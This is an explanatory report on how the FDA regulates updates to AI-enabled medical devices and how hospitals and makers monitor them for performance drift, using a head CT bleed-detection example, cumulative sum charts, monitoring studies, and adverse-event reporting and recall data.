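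The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, which are the same for a first update. The results might look like this, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Test | Requirement | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, new scanner | Interval entirely above 85% | 273 of 300 bleeds, or 91% (87% to 94%) | Pass |
| Specificity, new scanner | Interval entirely above 85% | 270 of 300 scans without a bleed, or 90% (86% to 93%) | Pass |
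| Change in sensitivity, older scanners | Interval entirely above −5 points | −3.0 points (−5.8 to −0.2) | Fail |

The retrained model works well on the new scanner but does worse than the original on older ones. Of 400 bleeds on older scanners, the original version found 360. The new version misses 22 of those and finds 10 that the original missed, for a total of 348. The measured loss of three points is within the five-point limit, but the test can't rule out a loss of more than five points. The maker therefore records the failure and doesn't release the update. If the new version had missed only 14 of the bleeds the original found, the confidence interval for the change would have run from −3.4 to +1.4 points, and the maker could have released the update without asking the FDA.

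After a failed test, the maker looks for the cause and may repeat the test if the cause has nothing to do with the plan, such as corrupted files in the test set. It can't relax the five-point limit or use two radiologists instead of three without going back to the FDA. In one of the guidance's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission even though its plan listed the software change. The head CT maker can't send the failed version only to hospitals with the new scanner, because its plan provides for a single version everywhere.

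The maker could retrain the model and test it again under the same plan, but the FDA asks makers how they will prevent a version from passing by chance after repeated attempts on the same test scans.

An update to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, followed a similar process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and no patient could appear in both the training and test data. The protocol also required a check that the updated model was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups.

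### Locked and adaptive models

The head CT software in this example has a **locked** model, which gives the same scan the same score every time until the maker installs a new version. The maker **updates it in steps**, with people retraining the model, examining the test results and deciding whether to release each version. A **continuously learning** model changes during use because software retrains it and applies the changes automatically. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked.

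The guidance covers all of these arrangements. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests that makers set boundaries on what the software may change and advises them to discuss such plans with the agency first.

Continuous learning would be difficult for the head CT software because a model needs a correct reading of each new scan to learn from it, and a panel of radiologists can't read every scan. The software could learn from ordinary radiology reports, but the radiologists writing them would have seen its alerts, and the model might learn to repeat errors it had helped to cause. The maker would also need an automatic test that could block a worse version before it reached patients. If the software learned separately at each hospital, the maker would have to run that test at every site, since a good result at one would be weak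 evidence about the model at another.

### Changes to the intended use

A plan can't change what a device is for. In the feeding-tube example, the maker also trains its model to recognize a collapsed lung on the same X-rays and finds that the new function is as accurate as the old one. The maker still needs a new submission. Adding an alert for skull fractures to the head CT software would also require one. The FDA reviewed that software as a way to get bleeds read sooner and has not considered how urgent a fracture alert should be or what harm a missed fracture could do.

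The same reasoning applies to a change of user. One of the FDA's examples is software that helps primary care clinicians assess skin lesions. A version for patients would need a new submission because it would create risks that the original plan doesn't address.

The FDA also generally expects a planned change to stay within the device's indications for use, which specify the condition and patients it is meant for. The agency may allow limited exceptions, such as naming an additional compatible device. If the head CT software is indicated only for adults, its maker couldn't use a plan to extend it to children.

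Some changes within the indications need a submission too. In another example, the maker of shoulder ultrasound software retrains its model and wants to advertise better performance in a group of children the device already covers. The maker needs a new submission because the plan doesn't list that change.

### How many devices have plans

Few makers use change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan.

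Other counts differ. Almarie and colleagues found plans in 28 of their 168 device summaries for 2024 alone (16.7%). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology AI devices with plans through April 2026, of which the FDA cleared 22 in 2025. The 28 devices from 2024 and these 22 total 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found over three years. Poor records may explain part of the difference, because the FDA's database and the devices' own summaries did not match for 9 of the 34 radiology devices. Even at the highest of these rates, about five in six devices had no plan, although the 2025 clearances suggest that use is growing in radiology.

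Dabek and colleagues say the low uptake may be a missed opportunity and that its causes have not been identified. One likely reason is that a plan can cover only changes the maker foresees when it applies. Foreseeing changes is especially hard for a maker whose product relies on another company's general-purpose model, because that company may alter the model.

The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. Of the 43 devices, 90% had a public list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. On the radiology review's eight-point scale for completeness, the public documents scored from zero to eight, with a mean of five. The review found no mention in the summaries of continuous performance monitoring or preset drift triggers for retraining.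 Hospitals can't check whether the confidential plans contain them.

### Whether small changes add up

Critics worry that a series of permitted changes could produce a device quite different from the one the FDA reviewed. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises this concern about algorithms that continue to learn, but it also applies to software updated in steps. Suppose the head CT software finds 90% of bleeds and loses three percentage points with each update. If each version may lose up to five points compared with the previous one, every update could pass a large enough test. After three updates, the software would find only 81% of bleeds.

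Comparing each version with the original device would stop this decline at the second update, when the total loss reached six points. The comparison is probably the most useful of the FDA's safeguards, but it detects only losses in what the maker measures. If a new version found ten more thin bleeds than the original but ten fewer large ones, its overall sensitivity would be unchanged, so the maker would need separate criteria for different types of bleed.

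The short list of changes and the assessment of their cumulative effect also limit how far a device can differ from the original. The statute's rule on predicates prevents a changed version from serving as the basis for other devices, at least until the FDA clears that version in a later submission.

Outside review of the changes themselves is limited. A maker that later files a new submission should summarize the updates it has made under the plan, but the FDA doesn't intend to reassess whether they were adequate. Until then, the test results stay in the maker's records, where an FDA inspector might examine them.

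In the guidance, the FDA also asks makers whether they have criteria for returning a device to an earlier version. The original version is an obvious choice because the FDA found it acceptable without any of the changes. After several years, though, it may no longer suit a hospital's scanners or patients.

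## Performance drift and how it is measured

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA uses the terms data drift, concept drift and model drift interchangeably for changes that can make a deployed device less accurate. Three kinds of change are worth separating because each affects a device differently and a hospital needs different evidence to find it.

| What changes | Hospital example | Effect on the head CT software |
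|---|---|---|
| The inputs (data drift) | The hospital buys a scanner that produces sharper images | Sensitivity and specificity may fall, rise or stay the same |
| How common the disease is | A nearby clinic for minor injuries closes, and its patients come to the emergency department | A smaller share of alerts is correct, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same |
| The relation between input and disease (concept drift) | The hospital starts treating strokes through a catheter, and dye from the procedure sometimes leaks into the brain, where it looks like blood on a later scan | False alarms increase, because a bright patch is less likely to be a bleed |

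A change in inputs does not always do harm. In an earlier example, the software found 92% of bleeds on newer scanners and 70% on older ones. If a hospital replaced all its older scanners, nearly every image would be different from before, but the software would find a larger share of bleeds. If the software is equally accurate for men and women, scanning more men would not change its overall accuracy.

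Performance can also fall while the inputs look the same. Suppose a model predicts nausea after surgery from a patient's age, sex, smoking history and blood tests, and the anesthesia department then starts giving more effective anti-nausea drugs. The patients are similar to earlier ones, but fewer become ill, so the model now overestimates their risk. The hospital can detect this only by comparing the model's predictions with what happened to the patients, not by monitoring the inputs alone.

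### Measuring against a reference standard

The main difficulty in checking the head CT software's sensitivity against a reference standard is collecting enough scans. A standard approximation gives the number of true bleeds needed:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 139 bleeds. If 5% of scanned patients have a bleed, the hospital needs about 2,800 scans. A hospital that scans 1,000 patients a month would collect them in just under three months. One that scans 100 a month would need more than two years, and its patients or equipment might have changed again by then.

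Narrowing the margin to two points takes 865 bleeds, or about 17,300 scans. Measuring sensitivity in subgroups also takes more scans, because each subgroup needs its own 139 bleeds. If one scanner model produces a tenth of the hospital's images, the hospital has to collect about 28,000 scans to measure sensitivity on that scanner to within five points.

To measure sensitivity, a hospital also has to look for bleeds in the scans that the software didn't flag. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed and the software flags 45 of them. If the hospital checks only flagged scans, it will find only those 45 bleeds and calculate a sensitivity of 100% instead of 90%. Statisticians call this verification bias.

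Radiologists read every head CT, so a hospital can check the software against their final reports, which the American College of Radiology (2025) calls the primary clinical reference standard for this purpose. With thousands of scans, it will probably use a program to extract the diagnosis from each report, and small errors in that step can greatly change the measured performance. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, the program correctly identifies all 50 with a bleed but wrongly adds 10 of the 950 without one, perhaps because it misread "no evidence of hemorrhage". The head CT software flags 45 of the real bleeds and, with a specificity of 90%, one of the 10 false ones. Its measured sensitivity is 46 out of 60, or 77%, although its true sensitivity is 90%. The college recommends that experts review cases in which the AI's result differs from the report, which would catch most of these errors.

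### The cumulative sum chart

A hospital that recalculates sensitivity every three months could take that long to notice a sudden decline. Factories had a similar problem with defective products, and industrial statisticians developed the cumulative sum chart to detect a change sooner. The chart keeps a running total that rises with each error and falls with each success.

Suppose the head CT software normally misses 10% of bleeds, and the hospital wants to know if that figure rises to 20%. Each result changes a running total by an amount that depends on how much more likely that result is at the higher rate. A miss is twice as likely at 20% as at 10%, so each miss adds ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10), or 0.69. A detected bleed is slightly less likely at 20%, and ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) is −0.12, so each detected bleed subtracts 0.12. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit, in this example 3. The total never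 falls below zero, because a long run of good results could otherwise push it so low that many later misses would occur without setting off the alarm.

| Bleed | Software's result | Running total |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Detected | 0.00 |
| 2 | Missed | 0.69 |
| 3 | Detected | 0.58 |
| 4 | Missed | 1.27 |
| 5 | Missed | 1.96 |
| 6 | Detected | 1.84 |
| 7 | Missed | 2.54 |
| 8 | Detected | 2.42 |
| 9 | Missed | 3.11 (alarm) |

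If the software's miss rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, the alarm comes after about 53 bleeds on average. If the rate is still 10%, a false alarm comes about once every 630 bleeds. A hospital that sees 50 patients with bleeds a month would therefore take about a month to detect the decline and have roughly one false alarm a year. During that month the software would miss about 11 bleeds, up from about five before the decline. A lower alarm limit would shorten the delay but produce more false alarms.

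The chart detects the change it was designed for well, but it is much worse at detecting smaller ones. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 12%, the total would still tend to fall, and the hospital might wait a very long time for an alarm. The chart also doesn't estimate the new miss rate, so the hospital would have to measure it after an alarm. It depends on the same information as any other measurement of sensitivity, because the total can't rise until someone discovers that the software missed a bleed.

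### Late answers and answers the AI has influenced

Some devices make predictions that can't be checked for a long time. A model that predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days can't be judged for 30 days, and one that predicts a second cancer may take years to judge. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest also monitoring how well such a model predicts an earlier outcome, such as survival to day five. A change in this early performance would be a warning, although a model could still predict early deaths well while getting worse at predicting later ones.

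Radiology reports arrive quickly, but the radiologists who write them have usually seen the AI's output. Suppose the head CT software misses five of 50 bleeds, and radiologists, reassured by the lack of an alert, overlook two of those five. The reports then contain 48 bleeds, of which the software flagged 45, so its measured sensitivity is 94%. If radiologists come to rely on the software more and overlook four of the five, its measured sensitivity rises to 98%, even though patients are worse off.

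Expert review of disagreements between the software and the report wouldn't reveal findings that both missed. To find those, the hospital would need radiologists who haven't seen the AI's output to reread a random sample of scans. Such misses are rare, so even this review may not find any. If there are four in 1,000 scans, a random sample of 100 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none.

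An AI prediction can also change the outcome later used to judge it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses software that predicts whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. Doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient whom the software rated as high-risk, which makes the prediction look correct.

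### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

When software detects a bleed on a head CT, the bleed is already there, so later treatment doesn't change whether the software was right. Software that predicts a future event is harder to assess, because it is usually meant to help clinicians prevent that event, and if they succeed, a correct prediction can look wrong.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to develop septic shock, a life-threatening response to infection, and 40 of them would develop it with ordinary care. Clinicians give all 100 early antibiotics, which prevent half of those cases. Only 20 patients develop shock, so the model's measured positive predictive value is 20%, although it would have been 40% without the extra treatment. A hospital that relied on the lower figure might stop using a model that was saving lives.

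Jean Feng, a statistician at the University of California, San Francisco, has studied this problem with scientists from the FDA's device center. Their papers are research and don't state FDA policy. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) starts with the simple solution of monitoring only the patients who didn't receive extra treatment. These are mostly patients whom the model rated as low-risk, so its overall error rate among them can differ from its error rate among all patients. The error rate among untreated patients can also change simply because clinicians start to treat more people.

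The researchers therefore test calibration among untreated patients with similar predictions. Of those to whom the model gave a 20% risk, about 20% should have the outcome, however many other patients clinicians treated. The test works under either of two conditions. The first is that treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk, and the same other recorded characteristics if these affect treatment, would have had the same outcomes without treatment. The second is that any bias caused by clinicians acting on unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, stays constant. A constant bias doesn't set off an alarm because it doesn't look like a change. A hospital can't fully verify either condition from its own records.

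In simulations, the team applied a type of cumulative sum chart to the untreated patients and varied how much clinicians trusted the model. Trust delayed the alarm most when the model had become less accurate for high-risk patients. Clinicians who relied on it heavily treated nearly all of those patients, so few were left untreated to show the decline, and the alarm came much later. When the decline affected low-risk patients as well, trust made little difference.

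The team also tested the method on records of 2,434 patients in a surgical registry, using a real version of the nausea model described above. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019, left it unchanged and simulated monitoring from December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, but the chart suggested that the shift had begun in May, so a hospital using the model might have been unaware of it for months. Feng and colleagues list several possible causes, including changes in anti-nausea medication and in the kinds of patients who had surgery during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the chart couldn't show which was responsible.

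When the model was retrained after every 10 patients, its calibration stayed good enough to avoid an alarm. Its ability to separate patients who would become ill from those who wouldn't was still modest, at 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A well-calibrated model can therefore be of limited use, and a hospital that monitors only calibration may not notice.

The 2023 study asked what a hospital should monitor in the first place. It simulated the readmission software under 12 scenarios and compared several charts:

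- The simplest chart used observed predictive values and ignored the effect of treatment. It was the fastest to detect a decline that affected all patients but among the slowest in some other scenarios.
- Charts that corrected for treatment and tracked average predictive values were easy to interpret, but they needed more patients to detect a decline.
- Charts that looked for overconfident predictions in any subgroup were consistently the most sensitive of the corrected methods. Their alarms are harder to interpret, since the model may have been badly calibrated for a small group from the start.

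Feng and colleagues also simulated assigning patients to treatment partly at random, which removes the bias by design. This sped up detection in some scenarios and slowed it in others. Random assignment would raise ethical objections if clinicians already regarded the software's advice as part of good care.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding*, point out that these charts can show that performance has changed but not by how much. In their simulations, when the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's observed positive predictive value was about 65% below its true value, and its observed sensitivity was about 40% below.

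They propose estimating how many cases the additional treatment prevented and adding them to the observed cases. In the septic shock example, the hospital would observe 20 cases among the 100 flagged patients, estimate that treatment had prevented another 20, and recover the true predictive value of 40%. The method worked well in their simulations, where they knew how effective the treatment was. A hospital would have to estimate this from patient records, and if it wrongly believed that treatment had prevented 30 cases, it would calculate a predictive value of 50%. The method also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes and to software that makes one prediction per patient and influences care only through its alerts.

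### Monitoring at Mayo Clinic

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on monitoring AI in ordinary care, concludes that direct evidence from live monitoring is still limited. One of the more detailed accounts, *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), comes from Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system with its own AI engineers. It describes how Mayo monitors 17 algorithms that its radiology staff developed. Together the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week, and most of them outline or measure organs, or process images.

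Monitoring began in earnest in spring 2024. Each day, an automated system emails engineers about technical failures, and staff can report errors. Each week, the team examines how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed, and whether the images or patients have changed. The software raises an alert if, for example, a new scanner model appears in the data. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm in depth and asks its users for their opinions.

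Most of the problems this system found were in the delivery of images. Weekly runs of one algorithm, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, dropped to zero because someone had changed the label on a type of MRI scan and the routing software no longer recognized it. A prostate algorithm stopped running after a change in the hospital's computer systems, and the team retired it because another model was available.

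A third case was closer to drift in the usual sense. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck began to fail often during 2024. Each failure looked different to the staff who reported it, and the team found the pattern only at the annual review. Many of the failures involved new photon-counting CT scanners, which often produce larger images and thinner slices than the scanners used to develop the algorithm. When the algorithm failed, specialists outlined the arteries by hand, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 to 44 minutes. The team stopped sending the algorithm images above a certain size or below a certain slice thickness and developed a new model to handle such images.

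These failures were easy to count because the algorithm produced no output. If it had produced a plausible but wrong outline, the team would have depended on someone noticing. For three algorithms, Mayo keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected, so it can compare them directly with the AI's versions. But Cook and colleagues don't report accuracy over time for any of the 17 algorithms, so their study provides good evidence that monitoring finds broken connections, but only weak evidence about whether it finds declining accuracy.

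### Monitoring without the right answers

Some researchers hope to avoid the cost of a reference standard by looking for indirect signs of performance problems. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tested this approach at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in the United Kingdom, in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026). Some of the team work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. The system is federated, meaning each trust processes its own images and shares only summary results.

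The study was a simulation using old chest X-rays, 898 from one site and 564 from the other. Two commercial AI products analyzed them, and FAMOS monitored the images, the AI's findings, and how often human readers agreed with the AI.

To find unusual images, the system converted each X-ray into numerical features and measured its distance from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site, mostly because of poor positioning, medical devices or other visible problems. This could help a hospital improve its X-rays. But the number isn't evidence of drift, because the researchers derived the threshold from the same images in a way that would flag a little under a tenth of them whether or not there was drift.

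FAMOS tracked the AI's findings with cumulative sum charts, which compared how often each product reported a condition with the rate expected for patients of that age and sex. The charts were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. Most findings were stable, but four charts raised an alarm, including one for a rise in reports of a mass in the center of the chest. Such a rise could mean that the AI had become less accurate or that more patients had the condition, or it could be a false alarm. The researchers set each chart's false-alarm probability at about 5% and did not adjust for the number of charts, so with 40 charts they could expect about two false alarms even if nothing had changed.

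To study how often readers agreed with the AI, the researchers recruited four readers at each site. Each reader accepted or rejected the AI's output for 180 X-rays in 10 sessions over three months. Agreement didn't increase at the first site. At the second, the statistical model implies a rise from about 70% at the start to about 83% by the tenth session. No individual reader's chart crossed its limit. The readers may have begun to trust the AI too much, or they may have learned when it was right. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart without knowing the correct diagnoses.

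The study showed that the software could run inside two hospital networks and display results on a dashboard in about 20 seconds. It didn't test whether the alarms correspond to real declines in accuracy. The researchers could have tested this by introducing a known fault, such as a degraded version of one product, and checking whether the charts detected it. The findings on images and AI outputs come from only one site, because the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days and the team tried to extract the second site's data too late.

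### What the FDA asked, and the answers

The FDA published its request for comment on September 30, 2025, and accepted replies until December 1. It stated that the document was neither draft nor final guidance and didn't propose any change in policy, so it binds no one. The agency wanted to hear about methods that hospitals and makers already use on a large scale. Its questions fall into six groups:

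1. which measures of safety and performance people use, and over what period;
2. what tools they use, and how they combine automated monitoring with expert review;
3. where the data come from, and how they deal with gaps and errors;
4. what triggers a closer investigation, and how they respond to a decline;
5. how users affect performance, and what training or design keeps use safe;
6. what other practices, obstacles and incentives matter, including privacy.

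Professional bodies differ on what AI outputs should be checked against. The American College of Radiology favors comparing them with radiologists' reports. Its national registry, Assess-AI, does this automatically and lets hospitals compare their results with those of others. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) emphasizes sets of images that several experts have labeled. These labels are more reliable than routine reports, but a locked model will get the same score on a fixed set of images every time, even if the hospital's patients and scanners have changed. Hospitals need recent local cases to detect that kind of drift.

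RSNA recommends that hospitals use control charts to decide when to investigate, rather than react to single results. A hospital would investigate if performance moved several standard deviations from its historical average, or if many consecutive results fell on the same side of that average. RSNA also describes monthly comparisons with other institutions and an annual human review. After a change such as a scanner upgrade, RSNA would have hospitals try to correct any resulting problem and also recalculate the baseline. Recalculating is reasonable if the new results are acceptable, but a hospital that resets its baseline after every upgrade could start to treat a lower sensitivity as normal.

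The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) and the American College of Radiology (ACR) both want hospitals to look for the cause of a decline in performance before attributing it to the model. According to RSNA, problems such as a new scanner with unfamiliar image labels, or temporary staff who use the software incorrectly, are far more common than true drift. Mayo Clinic's experience supports this. The ACR says that if patients might be at risk, a hospital may suspend the software or return to an earlier version while it investigates.

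The American Hospital Association (2025) wants the FDA to set monitoring standards for device makers, with stricter monitoring for riskier devices, and says that some rural and other hospitals lack the staff to monitor devices themselves. It also suggests that reports of device failures include information on the model's stability and on differences between its training data and the hospital's patients. AMIA (2025) wants continuous monitoring for drift to become standard practice, with results for subgroups and public reporting of combined data from many institutions.

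None of these four replies specifies how large a fall in accuracy should prompt action, or reports how often the recommended methods have detected one. The American College of Radiology acknowledges that radiologists often can't verify a complex measurement without a lot of manual work, and that confirming a risk score may require following the patient over time. It also asks the FDA to count participation in registries like its own toward makers' monitoring commitments. The college would benefit, but a shared registry is also one of the few practical ways for small hospitals to collect enough cases.

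The device lawyer Jennifer Newberger questioned what the FDA would do with the answers. In *Request for Comments* (2025), she argues that new requirements specific to AI-enabled devices would need a change in the statute. This seems too broad, because the FDA can already make monitoring a special control when it creates a new device type through De Novo. Her argument is stronger for devices already in use that the agency authorized without such a condition.

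### What monitoring can't show about one patient

Suppose a hospital has measured the head CT software's sensitivity at 90%, to within five percentage points, and its cumulative sum chart has raised no alarm. A radiologist opens an unflagged scan that is blurred because the patient, who is elderly, moved. The 90% is an average over everyone with a bleed, including many people with large bleeds that the software almost never misses. The radiologist can't tell from it whether this patient has a thin bleed that the software missed. Sensitivity on blurred scans would be more relevant, but few hospitals would have enough of these scans to calculate it precisely, and those patients would still differ from one another.

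In the earlier example, the software misses about 11 bleeds before the chart detects that its miss rate has doubled, and the alarm doesn't show which patient's bleed it will miss next. Even when there is no alarm, the software misses about five bleeds a month at a hospital that sees 50, because its normal miss rate is 10%.

Input checks apply to individual scans, and some drift detectors compare several models' outputs on the same case. But the AI doesn't necessarily get an unusual scan wrong. Luis and colleagues didn't test whether the AI products made more errors on the 78 X-rays that FAMOS flagged, and a system that checks for poor positioning and medical devices may not flag a scan with a thin bleed.

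## Who must look for failures, and what gets reported

The law doesn't require most makers or hospitals to measure how accurate an AI-enabled device is during use. But the Medical Device Reporting rule, Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, does require them to report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions once they know of them. The FDA can respond to violations with seizures, injunctions, fines and criminal prosecution, according to its nonbinding guide to the rule, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016).

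A reporting rule works best for failures that people notice. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but when the head CT software misses a bleed, it gives no alert, just as it gives none for a patient who has no bleed.

### What makers and hospitals have to report

The rule covers deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, and three of its definitions decide most cases:

- A **serious injury** is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment or damage to the body, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such permanent harm.
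- A **malfunction** is a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim in the labeling.
- A device **caused or contributed to** a death or serious injury if it was, or may have been, a factor. This includes harm that results from poor design, labeling or user error.

The deadlines for hospitals below come from FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

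| Who reports | Event | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death | The FDA and the maker | 10 work days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | The maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 work days |
| Hospital | Malfunction without death or serious injury | No duty, but it may tell the FDA | None |
| Maker | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | The FDA | 30 calendar days |
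| Maker | Event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | The FDA | 5 work days |

The FDA can also ask a maker in writing for five-day reports. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires hospitals to keep files on adverse events and send the agency an annual summary. Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duties as hospitals, but physicians' offices don't.

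A maker's 30-day reporting deadline starts when any employee becomes aware of an event, so it can start when a sales representative hears about an injury from a radiologist. A hospital's deadline starts when medical personnel obtain information about a reportable event, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR Part 803*, 2024).

A maker can also become aware of a serious problem through its own trend analysis. If a cumulative sum chart shows that the head CT software has begun to miss twice as many bleeds, the maker may have five work days to tell the FDA. A competitor that keeps no such chart has nothing to report until a customer complains. The rule therefore gives makers little reason to look for a decline in performance, although they must still evaluate complaints under their quality systems.

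### A bleed that the software and the radiologist both miss

Suppose the head CT software's labeling lists its sensitivity as 90%, and its sensitivity at one hospital is also 90%. A woman comes in after a fall with a thin bleed inside her skull. The software scores her scan below the threshold and raises no alert. Two hours later a radiologist reads the scan and misses the bleed too. The hospital sends her home, and the next day she returns unconscious and needs emergency surgery.

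The definition of a malfunction can be read two ways here. The maker can argue that its software didn't malfunction, because the labeled sensitivity already allows for one missed bleed in ten and this was one of those. The patient's lawyer could answer that hospitals buy the software to flag scans with bleeds, and that it didn't perform as intended on this one.

The maker's reading is more workable. At a hospital that sees 50 patients with bleeds a month, the software misses about 60 bleeds a year. If 500 such hospitals used it and every miss were a reportable malfunction, the FDA would receive 30,000 reports a year about a product that was as accurate as its labeling claimed. A decline in accuracy at a few hospitals would be hard to find among those reports.

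But on this reading, only a change in the miss rate is a malfunction, never a single miss. If the software's sensitivity had fallen to 80%, the device would no longer meet a claim in its labeling, which is a malfunction under the rule. Only someone who measures sensitivity could detect the fall, because the woman's own case would look the same with or without it.

In the maker's risk assessment, the miss is a normal-condition risk that the maker estimated and accepted before selling the device. But the rule has no category for "expected error" and no general exemption for harm that a maker predicted. Because this patient suffered a serious injury, whether anyone has to report the injury depends more on whether the software may have been a factor in it than on whether the miss counts as a "malfunction."

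The maker might argue that the software wasn't a factor in the missed bleed. Triage software only moves scans up the queue, so without it the radiologist would have read this scan at the same time and could have missed the bleed anyway. But an alert would have brought the scan forward and given the radiologist a reason to look harder, and the lack of one may have been falsely reassuring. "May have been a factor" is a low threshold, so reporting seems the better course. Under the rule, a maker or hospital need not report an event if a person qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a physician, reasonably concludes that the device played no part, but careful physicians could disagree about that in a case like this one.

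The radiologist may also have made a user error, by reading the scan less carefully because there was no alert when the manual warns against doing so. The FDA wants makers to report such events like any others, because user errors often reflect problems with the labeling or the interface. A maker may leave an event out only if user error was the sole cause and there was no device-related death or serious injury. If the radiologist would have missed the bleed regardless, the error had nothing to do with the device, but the radiologist may not know whether the missing alert made a difference.

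Someone has to find the case before anyone can argue about its category. After the second scan, a physician would need to reopen the first scan and see the thin bleed, check whether the software had flagged it, and consider the missing alert as a possible cause. A reviewer could easily stop after seeing the bleed and record a radiologist's error. If the woman had gone to a different hospital the next day, the first hospital might never have learned of the bleed.

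The maker would usually depend on the hospital to tell it about the failure. A hospital reports a serious injury only to the maker, which then decides whether the event meets the rule's conditions for reporting to the FDA. If the hospital had caught the bleed before the woman was harmed, it would have had no duty to report anything, and people elsewhere might never have learned from the near miss.

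### What the FDA's database contains

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The American Hospital Association complains that the database has categories only for malfunction, injury and death, and none for risks specific to AI.

In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues tested whether such reports can reveal safety problems with AI. They reviewed 429 reports about devices with AI or machine learning and judged whether the AI might have contributed to each event.

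| Judgment | Reports | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Potentially related to AI | 108 | 25% |
| Too little information to tell | 148 | 34% |
| All others | 173 | 40% |

The true share of events involving AI could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to about 60%. The low figure assumes that none of the potential links were real, and the high figure assumes that all of them were and that the unclear reports also involved AI. This uncertainty comes mainly from the quality of the reports, so more reports of the same quality wouldn't reduce it.

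In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues studied the database on a larger scale, examining adverse event data for about 950 AI devices. They concluded that the existing system is insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. In their view, too much information is missing, and the standard categories are poorly suited to problems such as a change in the patients a model is used on.

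Recalls are stronger evidence, because a company has usually found a specific problem and acted on it. A software correction counts as a recall, even if the product stays in hospitals. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Branden Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (about 6%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

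Early recalls suggest that premarket testing missed something, but the 43% probably overstates the pattern. The FDA had authorized many of the devices only recently, and a device on sale for a year can't yet have had a later recall. Measurement errors can also come from ordinary software or hardware. A recall requires someone to notice the problem, so a low recall rate might mean that devices work well or that hospitals and makers don't check them closely.

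### A disputed case in sinus surgery

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (Reuters, February 2026) describes a contested set of injuries involving the TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons see where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to it in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterward it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most involved claims that the system had misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments.

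Two of the patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both sued in Texas, alleging that the system's AI contributed to their injuries, and one also argues that the product was safer before the change. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, denies the allegations. It told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to the injuries.

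The company is right that a report alone doesn't establish that the device caused harm. Under the reporting rule, filing one isn't an admission that it did, and the FDA doesn't confirm each account before publishing it. The database also doesn't count operations, so it can't show how often problems are reported per use. A device with five reports from 10,000 uses has 50 times the report rate of one with 10 reports from a million uses. Surgeons may have used TruDi much more after 2021, and publicity about injuries can prompt further reports.

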